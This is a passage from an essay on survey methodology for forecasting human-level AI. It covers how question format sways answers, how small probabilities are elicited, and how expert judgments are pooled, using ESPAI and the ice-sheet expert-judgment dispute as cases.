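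An analyst could avoid both lists by asking Mara to choose between two bets, one that pays a prize if HLMI exists by 2045 and one that pays the same prize if a coin lands heads. The analyst would then change the year until she has no preference, and that year is her median. But she could anchor on the starting year, and this third format may produce a different answer from the other two.

Analysts can check a format's accuracy more easily than whether it captures respondents' beliefs. Some of the narrower milestones have dates that have passed or soon will, so analysts can score each format's probabilities against what happened. A better score would be a good reason to prefer a format for forecasting, but it wouldn't prove that the answers matched what respondents believed. If researchers tend to expect progress too late, whichever format pulls them towards earlier dates will score better,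 even if it distorts their opinions more.

Until such evidence exists, the 24 years to HLMI that ESPAI published in 2023 is best understood as a compromise between two question formats, each given to half the respondents. There is no particular reason to think that an equal split puts the estimate at the right point between them. If the survey had given three quarters of its respondents fixed probabilities, it would have published a shorter time, even if everyone's beliefs were the same.

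### Very small probabilities

The form of the answer can matter far more when the event is unlikely. Most people asked for a percentage think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million both become 0% or 1%. A government would treat those two chances of a disaster very differently, because one is a thousand times the other.

Rounding can distort an average badly. Suppose 1,000 respondents all believe a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If 900 of them type 0% and 100 type 1%, the mean is 0.1%, ten times what they all believe. The median is 0%, which is no better for comparing this disaster with others.

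The effect that Karger and colleagues (2023) found among college graduates, who were estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100, was much larger. In the percentage form, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. Among those who read the examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", it was 1 in 15 million. The ratio is

$$\frac{1/20}{1/15{,}000{,}000} = 750{,}000.$$

One of the examples, the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, shows how much these answers differ. An answer of 5% makes human extinction 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning, while an answer of 1 in 15 million makes it one-fiftieth as likely. Few people would hold both views if they saw the comparison, but neither group had to consider its answer in the other form.

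In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that released the results, readers disagreed about whether the form of the answer or the examples were responsible. One blamed the form, arguing that people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and other long shots, and percentages used for things like elections, so 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal. Another thought the list of very rare events given as examples had more influence, and offered a small bet on it.

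The second reader also sketched an experiment to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer's form. Some respondents would answer in percentages after reading about rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying by lightning. Others would answer in the form "1 in X" after reading about common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The percentage group will give the tiny answers if the examples are responsible, and the "1 in X" group will if the form is.

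A complete version would have six groups, combining each form with rare examples, common examples or no examples. The analysis should use the logarithms of the answers, because otherwise a few answers of 50% would hide every difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The original gap on that scale is $\log_{10} 750{,}000 \approx 5.9$. If the examples alone moved the median by 4 and the form alone by 1.9, the examples would account for a factor of 10,000 and the form for a factor of about 80. The two causes may also reinforce each other, and detecting that would require the full set of groups.

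### Do researchers who answer 5% mean 5%?

ESPAI's extinction questions also ask for a percentage. If researchers react to the form of the answer as the graduates did, a different form might have produced a median of one in a million instead of 5%. Katja Grace considers this objection in AI Impacts' FAQ and thinks it is unlikely to be a big problem.

She first argues that answers of 5% are unlikely to be tiny probabilities rounded up, since a respondent who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%. If 5% stood for something tiny, either those answers would be confused as well, or many people would hold views above 10% and hardly anyone near 5%, which would be odd. She suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% do stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and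 would barely change the mean. Even if a fifth of respondents typed 1% and meant practically zero, the mean of 16.2% would be too high by only 0.2 percentage points.

This argument against rounding is convincing, but rounding can't explain the graduates' answers either. Their median was also 5% when they answered in percentages. Presumably most of them had no number in mind and picked one that felt small on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than starting with 1 in 15 million and rounding it up to 5%. Researchers could do the same, even if many of them answer 10% or 50%.

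Grace also points out that the effect was extreme and surprising and that, as far as she knew in October 2025, it had been seen only once. She says that if it proved real even among people with a lot of mathematical training, it would still be unclear whether the lower answers are more reliable. That is a fair point, since a list of lightning strikes and similar accidents may make any danger seem remote. She adds that if people settled on low numbers after seeing more examples, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower probabilities, but in ESPAI they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This argument is weaker, because worried people may think about the subject more.

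An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the XPT's participants, because most of the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could be large. Another commenter imagined the experts' median changing from 2% to 1 in 50,000, a thousandfold change that would still be 750 times smaller than the graduates'.

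A replication with AI researchers would settle more than further argument. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* already listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among five topics for the institute's future research. In November 2025 one of LEAP's authors said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and that results would follow. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

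ESPAI could easily run the test by adding a fourth version of its extinction question. If a random group of about 650 people, the size of its smallest existing groups, answered in the form "1 in X" without seeing any examples, analysts would learn whether the form alone changes researchers' answers. With that many people, even a tenfold drop in the median would be obvious.

### Asking for a range

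Many elicitations ask for a range instead of a date or a single probability. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format also produces a range, because the years a respondent gives for 10% and 90% form an 80% interval. If people judged their own uncertainty well, such intervals would contain the truth 80% of the time. In most studies they contain it much less often, which researchers call overconfidence.

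The wording of the request affects how overconfident people are. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people to estimate ranges for numerical facts, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some of the ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People did better when they gave the low and high limits in answer to separate questions than when they gave a range all at once, and better still when they also gave a median. This is probably because each separate question makes people look for more evidence, including evidence that points the other way.

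That result is slightly at odds with the EFSA guidance, which advises asking for the limits before any central value. Both could be right, since thinking about the central value may help if experts do it last.

Another approach is to let people choose their own confidence level. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen, in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), found that people give intervals of much the same width whatever confidence level they are asked for. When people could choose the confidence level for a supposed 90% interval, they sometimes said 50% or less. They seem to pick a range that sounds informative and ignore the percentage. If so, it makes sense to ask for the range first and the confidence afterwards.

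Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this order in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010) with epidemiologists, who predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists, who predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Each expert gave a low limit, a high limit, a best guess and, last, their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. Once rescaled to 80% confidence, the intervals contained the truth 68% of the time on average, which is too low but good compared with earlier studies. In the two studies that compared this method with intervals at a preset confidence level, experts were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves, but with 58 experts the size of the benefit was very uncertain. The groups in the Great Barrier Reef study, who answered the same four questions, came about as close to 80%.

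A four-question version for HLMI would ask for the earliest and latest plausible years, a best guess, and the probability that HLMI arrives between the two limits. Unlike a disease rate, which always has a value, HLMI may never arrive, so a fifth question would need to ask for the probability of that. Without it, if someone were 60% confident in the range from 2030 to 2070, analysts could not tell how much of the other 40% was for HLMI never arriving rather than arriving before 2030 or after 2070. Analysts also could not check soon whether the wider ranges were better calibrated. They could only try the questions on milestones that will resolve within a few years and hope that the benefit carries over to HLMI.

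### Letting respondents check their answers

Analysts who can't tell which format is best should assign respondents to formats at random, as ESPAI does. This reduces precision. With half the sample in each format, the standard error for either one is about 1.4 times what it would be if everyone answered in that format, and the standard error of the difference between them is twice that full-sample figure. In a survey of 1,700 people, the loss is worth accepting to learn that the format doubles the forecast. A panel of twelve is too small to split, but the facilitator can put the question to each expert in both formats, in random order, and ask the expert to resolve any contradiction. That takes perhaps ten extra minutes per question, and the expert's second answer won't be independent of the first.

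Surveys could also show respondents what their answers imply. In ESPAI, respondents typed numbers into text fields and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to those numbers. A survey could translate each answer into the other format: "You gave a 50% chance by 2043. This means you think it is equally likely to happen later than that, or never." Someone who had chosen 2043 as the earliest realistic date would notice the mistake. For a small probability, the translation could be "5% is 1 in 20".

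Feedback takes time to program and read. If each check took 30 seconds and a respondent answered five timing questions, the survey would grow from 15 minutes to 17 and a half, and some people would give up or decline. Showing a fitted curve is also risky, because three points don't determine it. Adamczewski found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98% for the same period. Such a curve would show people an opinion they had never expressed, and some would accept it because it looked scientific. It is safer to show only translations of the numbers they typed, plus one or two values in between, with a warning that the added values are estimates.

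Respondents who are shown their answers in a second format as a check need a way to change them. Analysts should keep both versions and decide in advance which to publish, so that they can't pick the one they like better. The revised answers aren't necessarily more accurate. A respondent may raise 1% to 5% after seeing it as "1 in 100" simply because the new format looks different, and the answer would then still depend on the format, which is the problem the check was supposed to solve.

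For that reason, only a random half of respondents should receive feedback at first. If the gap between 17 and 34 years mostly disappears among them, many of the original answers were mistakes that people wanted to correct. If the gap remains, respondents' answers still depend on the format they started with, even after they have seen what their numbers mean in both formats.

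## Combining the experts' answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of an event happening by 2050 at 2%, 10% and 80%. An analyst who has to publish a single number could correctly calculate 31%, 17% or 10%, depending on which standard method they use. The methods make different assumptions about why the experts disagree.

### Three ways to average probabilities

The mean of probabilities adds up the answers $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and divides by the number of experts:

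$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Here it gives 30.7%. The median is the middle answer, 10%.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 4 to 1. The analyst multiplies the odds, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back to a probability:

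$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

The pooled odds are about 0.209, which is a probability of 17.3%. (This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so people also call it log-odds pooling.)

The table shows what happens to each result if the third expert drops out, or if the first says 0.02% instead of 2%.

| Rule | All three experts | Without the 80% | With 0.02% in place of 2% |
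|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 30.7% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17.3% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

When most answers are low, the mean depends mainly on the highest one. Removing that expert can cut the mean to a fifth, but the mean hardly changes if another expert becomes a hundred times more confident that the event won't happen. The geometric mean of odds reacts strongly to both changes. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory, but advises using the geometric mean only if the extreme answers deserve to be taken at face value. An expert who answers 0.02% may have good evidence, or may just mean "very unlikely".

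With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled result 0%, unless another expert says 100%. This ruled the method out for ESPAI, where many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in almost any year. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones first, but the result depended heavily on where he set the limit. With the limit at odds of roughly 1 to 10, the geometric mean of odds came out close to the ordinary mean, so using the ordinary mean is a bit like treating answers below about 10% as 10% and answers above about 90% as 90%.

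Pooling odds can also give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose one expert gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, a 10% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2060, and a 10% chance of arriving later or never, while a second expert gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Pooling the odds for each outcome separately gives 40%, 10% and 40%, which add up to only 90%. Pooling the odds for arrival by 2060, which the experts put at 90% and 20%, gives 60%, but the pooled figures for the two periods before 2060 add up to 50%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 45%, 10% and 45%, and averages always add up to 100%.

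The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this kind of inconsistency to argue for the mean. It considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and can't tell which to trust. The natural answer is then the mean, 5.5%, because it gives each expert an even chance of being right. But sometimes both experts are partly right, because each knows something the other doesn't.

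### Extremizing

Suppose two experts both start from a 50% chance. Each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so each says 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces would put the odds at 16 to 1, or about 94%. All three averages give 80%, which would be right only if the experts had seen the same evidence.

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a general version of this. A weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible combination, because it doesn't behave as if it had collected the forecasters' information. The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power $d$ greater than 1:

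$$o_{\text{ext}} = o^{\,d}.$$

With $d = 2$, the two experts' 80% becomes 94%, as it should. The 17.3% from the three experts becomes 4.2%.

It moves down because the formula treats 50% as the starting point, so anything below 50% counts as evidence against the event. If the experts had started from a probability of 5%, then 17.3% would be evidence *for* the event. With starting odds of $o_0$, the formula becomes

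$$o_{\text{ext}} = o_0 \left(\frac{o}{o_0}\right)^{d},$$

and the result is 45% instead of 4%. For events that happen regularly, past frequencies can supply the starting point. For HLMI, the analyst would have to make it up.

Analysts also have to choose $d$, which they can estimate if they have enough resolved forecasts. Satopää, Baron and colleagues did this in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), using forecasts of geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The method worked well, and the best values of $d$ were between about 1.16 and 3.92. Values in that range would change the 17.3% in the example to anything from 13.9% to 0.2%, so using a value estimated for another subject could badly distort the result. For AI researchers who read the same papers, the right value is probably close to 1.

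For a forecast of dates, extremizing around 50% doesn't change the 50% year, since odds of 1 to 1 stay the same when raised to any power, but it makes the curve steeper on both sides. Extremizing the averaged HLMI curve from 2023 with $d = 2$ would keep the 50% year at 2047 but move the 10% year from 2027 to about 2034.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

When experts give whole curves, analysts can average them in two directions. They can take each year and average the experts' probabilities for it, as ESPAI does, or take each probability and average the experts' years, which is called quantile averaging:

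$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_{p,i}.$$

Suppose two experts' distributions are bell curves, one centred on 2040 and the other on 2080, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging their probabilities and averaging their quantiles both give a mean of 2060. Averaging probabilities produces two peaks, at 2040 and 2080. Its variance is $25 + 400 = 425$, where 25 comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 400 from the disagreement between them, so the standard deviation is about 20.6 years. Averaging quantiles produces a single peak at 2060 with a standard deviation of 5 years.

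Each expert puts the chance that the event happens between 2050 and 2070 at just over 2%. Averaging their probabilities also gives just over 2%, but averaging their quantiles gives 95%.

Averaging probabilities treats the disagreement as a reason for doubt, since either expert might be right. Quantile averaging treats it as error that cancels out. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, points out that the spread of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the second expert moved from 2080 to 2180, the peak would move to 2110 and the standard deviation would still be 5 years. He also proves that, for any set of experts,

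$$\text{variance (averaged probabilities)} \;\geq\; \text{average of the experts' variances} \;\geq\; \text{variance (averaged quantiles)}.$$

Quantile averaging makes sense for something like two thermometers that each read a little high or low. It could also suit experts who agree on how uncertain the date is and differ only through small, independent errors in where they centre their curves. But the two experts here are 40 years apart, and each claims to be right to within about ten years. At least one of them is therefore badly overconfident, and the quantile average keeps that overconfidence.

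Tests on real forecasts have given opposite results. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) used forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found evidence in favour of averaging quantiles. Cooke used 49 expert panels on scientific and policy subjects that had also answered test questions, and checked whether the true values fell inside the combined ranges about as often as they should. At the 5% significance level, averaged quantiles failed this check in 28 panels and averaged probabilities failed it in two.

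The difference probably comes from how much the experts disagreed. Economists who forecast inflation look at the same published figures and tend to give similar answers, so averaging their probabilities can easily make the combined forecast too wide. Experts on a scientific panel often give ranges that don't overlap. Forecasts of HLMI resemble the scientific panels' answers much more than the economists'.

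Whether one averages the experts' medians or their probability curves affects even the best estimate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a test question that asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged probability curve was close to 200. A few very high answers can raise an average of medians, but they have little effect on the middle of an averaged curve. Over 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging the curves first.

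An alternative to both averages is the median of the experts' curves, which is the same whether it is taken across probabilities or across quantiles. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the average of probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Experts rarely meet both conditions. In Cooke's 49 panels, about three quarters of the 530 experts individually failed the statistical test of accuracy.

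### Cooke's scores

If some experts are much better calibrated than others, it seems wasteful to count them all equally. Performance weighting gives each expert a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted mean of probabilities:

$$F(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i(t).$$

Weighting the experts who said 2%, 10% and 80% by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively gives a combined probability of 12.2%. Reversing the weights gives 51.2%. Cooke's classical model bases each expert's weight on two scores for their answers to test questions.

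The calibration score measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. For each question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $N$ questions, the analysts calculate the share $s_k$ of true values that fell into each interval $k$, and then

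$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N\, I(s,p)\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $I$ is 0 when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they move apart. $C$ is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose two invented experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions. Ana's four intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true values, so one value falls outside her 90% ranges, as expected, and she scores 0.68. Ben's contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, so five values fall outside his 90% ranges, and he scores 0.014.

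An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the second score, information, rewards narrow ones. The analysts choose a background range wide enough to include every expert's quantiles and the true value, with a margin of 10%. If $r_k$ is the share of that range covered by interval $k$, the information score is

$$K = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}.$$

On a background range from 0 to 100, Ana's quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and Ben's quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. An expert's actual score is the average over all the questions, but suppose these scores are typical.

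Each expert's weight is proportional to $C \times K$. Ana's product is about ten times Ben's, so she gets 91% of the weight even though his answers are five times as informative. Calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores usually differ by a factor of two or three, so calibration mostly decides the weights. The analysts also give no weight to experts whose $C$ is below a minimum, so a minimum of 0.05 would exclude Ben. They choose the minimum that gives the combined answer the best score.

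### Evidence on performance weighting

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 panels when both were judged on the test questions used to set the weights. This proves little, because the analysts chose the weights to do well on those questions. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. The real questions would be ideal, but their answers rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the test questions and check the result on the rest.

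Robert Clemen was the first to try this, leaving out one question at a time. In a preliminary sample of 14 panels, performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied his method to 28 panels and found a significant advantage, but they found none when they expanded the sample to 40.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and gives a simple example. One expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one of the tails gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the new combination gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same thing happens with every toss, because removing a result always favours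 the expert who gave it the lower probability. Over ten tosses, performance weighting therefore appears to give the actual results a probability about a hundred times lower than the original 50% forecast did.

Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 panels, rather than leaving out one question at a time. Performance weighting did significantly better overall, and its median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. But many of those splits used only one or two questions to set the weights, which makes the weights close to arbitrary. Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the questions to set the weights and 20% to check them. Performance weighting did better in 26 of their 33 panels. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 panels, it did better in 42.

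These wins are based on the product of the two scores. On calibration alone, equal weighting did better in the 49 panels, averaging 0.54 on the questions held back, compared with 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting won because its answers were much more informative. In Colson and Cooke's panels its information score was about double, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall might prefer the wider ranges if they are a little more reliable. So the claim that performance weighting is better depends partly on accepting Cooke's way of trading calibration against information, and Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of the studies that support the claim.

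Lin and Huang judged the method by a different score, the Brier score, which grades each prediction separately and adds up the grades. Cooke replied that such a score can't detect poor calibration in some simple cases. For example, an expert who always gives heads a 50% chance gets the same total after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails.

A more basic criticism is that experts' scores may be mostly luck. Wilson and Winkler, among others, have suggested that an expert who did badly may have been tired, or may have got questions that happened not to suit them. If so, their weight does not predict how well they will do on the real questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each test question among invented experts, which removed any lasting difference between the real experts. They did this 1,000 times for each panel. The real panel's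 average calibration score was among the top 5% of shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 cases, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

So in most panels, differences between experts do last from one test question to the next, though Cooke and colleagues think luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. But even when experts really differ in skill, ten or fifteen questions may not be enough to find the best ones. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. There are 560 ways to split these into 13 questions for setting the weights and three for checking them. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind support the method in general, but not any particular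 set of weights.

### Finding test questions for distant AI milestones

Food safety has many good test questions, such as the number of contaminated samples in a forthcoming inspection report, but Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on suitable questions can take longer than writing them.

For HLMI, analysts could ask about next year's benchmark results, the price of computing power or the revenue of AI companies. These questions are easy to score, but they favor people who follow the news and extrapolate trends well over twelve months. As with the superforecasters, nobody knows whether that skill carries over to distant events. Analysts could instead score old long-range forecasts, but very few researchers recorded any 20 years ago, and asking today's experts about past events would mainly test their memory.

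The outcomes of AI questions also tend to depend on each other. If a new training method works unexpectedly well, machines may reach ten milestones sooner than expected, all in the same year, and everyone who expected slow progress will be wrong ten times. The calibration score treats those as ten independent mistakes, so a single surprise could shift all of one expert's weight to another who made a lucky guess.

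In a survey like ESPAI, each respondent also judges only four narrower milestones, which is far too few to estimate calibration. Adding ten test questions with three quantiles each would probably double the length of a 15-minute questionnaire. A small panel could answer that many, and its organisers could at least find out who is badly overconfident about the next year or two. That would be useful, but it would hardly justify giving a few people nearly all the weight in a forecast for 2060.

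### The ice-sheet dispute

Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked experts how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level this century. Using performance weighting, they reported a median of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed the same answers and got a high-end figure of 53 cm rather than 84 cm.

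Bamber and Aspinall had invited 26 experts, of whom 13 answered. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100, not for the total rise. For West Antarctica, the weighted answers were 0.19, 1.56 and 16.94 mm a year.

Getting from these answers to a total took several more steps. Bamber and Aspinall fitted a curve to the three quantiles for each ice sheet, made assumptions about how the ice sheets' contributions were correlated, and combined the curves into a total rate for 2100. They then assumed that the rate would rise in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. If the rate in 2100 is $r$ mm a year, the total rise is about

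$$90 \times \frac{0.9 + r}{2} \text{ mm},$$

so a rate of 10 mm a year means about 49 cm. If melting instead speeds up late in the century, the same final rate gives a smaller total.

De Vries and van de Wal first kept the performance-weighted answers and changed only the curve-fitting. The curves were lognormal, a shape with a long upper tail and a fixed minimum. The experts had never given a minimum rate, so the analysts had to supply one. When de Vries and van de Wal chose the minimum that made each curve pass exactly through its three quantiles, the high-end figure rose from 84 to 117 cm, while the median stayed at 29 cm. When they set the minimum at −3 mm a year for all three ice sheets, the high-end figure fell to 70 cm. The choice of minimum thus moved the high-end estimate by 47 cm, because the minimum of a lognormal curve affects how far its upper tail stretches.

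De Vries and van de Wal objected mainly to the weighting, however. The experts disagreed widely about how fast the Antarctic ice sheets might melt, and the weighted high-end answers were near the top of the range of individual answers. De Vries and van de Wal concluded that a few experts with very high estimates happened to get a lot of weight. They proposed counting all experts equally and showing the disagreement. For each ice sheet and each quantile, they lined up the experts' answers from lowest to highest, fitted a smooth curve through them, and drew values from it at random. They calculated the total rise from each draw and repeated this 10,000 times.

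| Analysis of the same elicitation | Median rise | Rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall's original | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| Same weights, lognormal curves fitted exactly | 29 cm | 117 cm |
| Equal weights, de Vries and van de Wal's method | 35 cm | 53 cm |

Half of the simulated results lay between 38 and 77 cm, a wide range around the middle figure of 53 cm. Removing the highest and lowest answers changed the middle figure only to 52 cm. The new method raised the median and lowered the high-end figure, so it didn't simply make the forecast milder. It changed the weights, the averaging and the curve-fitting at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 31 cm drop came from each.

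Cooke joined the original team for its reply, *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century”* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016). They first corrected de Vries and van de Wal, who had written that the weights reflected how the experts rated their own expertise, when they came only from test questions. They also explained that their software had fitted the lognormal curves without needing a separate decision about the minimum, but accepted that other choices were possible.

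They then argued that the new method was just an unusual form of quantile averaging, which produces ranges that are too narrow. In 33 panels, including this one, quantile averaging failed the 5% test of accuracy 18 times. They compared performance weighting to climate scientists giving less weight to models that reproduce past temperatures badly, and said that combining experts' answers without testing the experts doesn't serve science.

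The argument about quantile averaging is weaker than it looks. The proof replaces the fitted curve with a single number, which would be the average of the experts' answers. But De Vries and van de Wal fitted a curve that rises from the lowest answer to the highest and reported the middle of the results, which is closer to a median. The 18 failures are therefore only indirect evidence against De Vries and van de Wal's method. Cooke's later table also gives quantile averaging a calibration score of 0.08 for this panel, which is poor compared with 0.40 for performance weighting and 0.49 for equal weighting but passes the 5% test.

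In *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) said they didn't question the classical model itself. They objected to presenting the result as what "the experts" think when only five of the 13 had more than a negligible weight. Colson and Cooke's table, which lists the study with ten experts, gives some support to this worry. One version of performance weighting has exactly the same scores there as the best expert alone, which suggests that the combination used only one person's answers.

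De Vries and van de Wal also reported that they couldn't reproduce the published averages from the published answers, not even the equally weighted ones, which should take only simple arithmetic. Before publishing, they had asked the original team for details but didn't get them. They repeated that the experts should have estimated the total rise directly. Even one such question would have let the analysts check whether the total they calculated from yearly rates matched what the experts believed.

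Both sides eventually agreed that the choice of curve needed more study. They still disagreed about whether a few well-calibrated experts can represent a divided field, and neither explained the mismatch in the published averages. In 2019, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgment* reported a new elicitation with separate forecasts for two levels of warming. It gave a 5% chance that the rise by 2100 would exceed 81 cm with 2 °C of warming, or 178 cm with 5 °C. The 81 cm figure is close to the disputed 84 cm, but it doesn't show that the original analysis was right, because the earlier figure wasn't a forecast for 2 °C of warming.

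## From raw survey answers to a published year

In the ice-sheet dispute, two teams used the same answers but published high-end figures of 84 and 53 cm. Analysts also reached different results from the 2023 ESPAI answers. Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. A year later, Adamczewski reanalysed the answers and recommended a single 50% year of 2073 for both. He changed how the curves were fitted, how they were averaged and which answers were included. Some of these changes moved the result by decades, while others had almost no effect.

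### From three numbers to a curve

The original analysis fits a curve to each respondent's three year-probability pairs and then averages the heights of all the curves in each year. The fitted curve is a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx.$$

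Here $t$ is the number of years since the survey, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve end at 1. The scale $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape $k$ decides how it bends. If the respondent's answers are probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the years $t_1, t_2, t_3$, the software looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \bigl(p_j - F(t_j)\bigr)^2$$

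as small as possible. Analysts call a formula like this, which measures how badly a curve fits, a loss function.

For a single question in a single format, Adamczewski thinks it may be better to skip all this and report the raw answers. But without curves, the analysts can't combine the two formats or compare survey waves. Waves are hard to compare directly because "in 20 years" meant 2042 to someone answering in 2022 and 2043 to someone answering a year later.

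Averaging the heights of curves also limits the effect of absurd answers. An answer of ten million years produces a curve that stays near zero for the next few centuries, so it lowers the average no more than any other near-zero curve would. Analysts therefore don't have to decide which answers are too large to be serious.

### Why a gamma curve can't match every answer

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, $k$ and $\theta$, but each respondent supplies three points. Changing $\theta$ multiplies every quantile by the same factor, so the ratios between quantiles depend only on $k$. If the analysts choose $k$ to match a respondent's ratio of the 50% year to the 10% year, that choice also fixes the curve's ratio of the 90% year to the 50% year, whatever the respondent said.

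Mara gave 2030, 2045 and 2090 as her 10%, 50% and 90% years, which are 7, 22 and 67 years after the 2023 survey. Her 50% year is about 3.1 times as far away as her 10% year, which requires a $k$ of about 2. With that $k$, her 90% year would be 2.3 times as far away as her 50% year. That puts it in 2074, which is 16 years before the date she gave. The least-squares fit spreads the error over all three points, giving her roughly 12% by 2030, 48% by 2045 and 93% by 2090.

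A gamma curve fits some sets of answers much better than Mara's, because she allows for a long delay. For example, the median answers for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve that passes through the first two points reaches 90% after 52 or 53 years.

Adamczewski ranked the fits from best to worst and found the median fit acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve went exactly through two of the three points and missed the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%.

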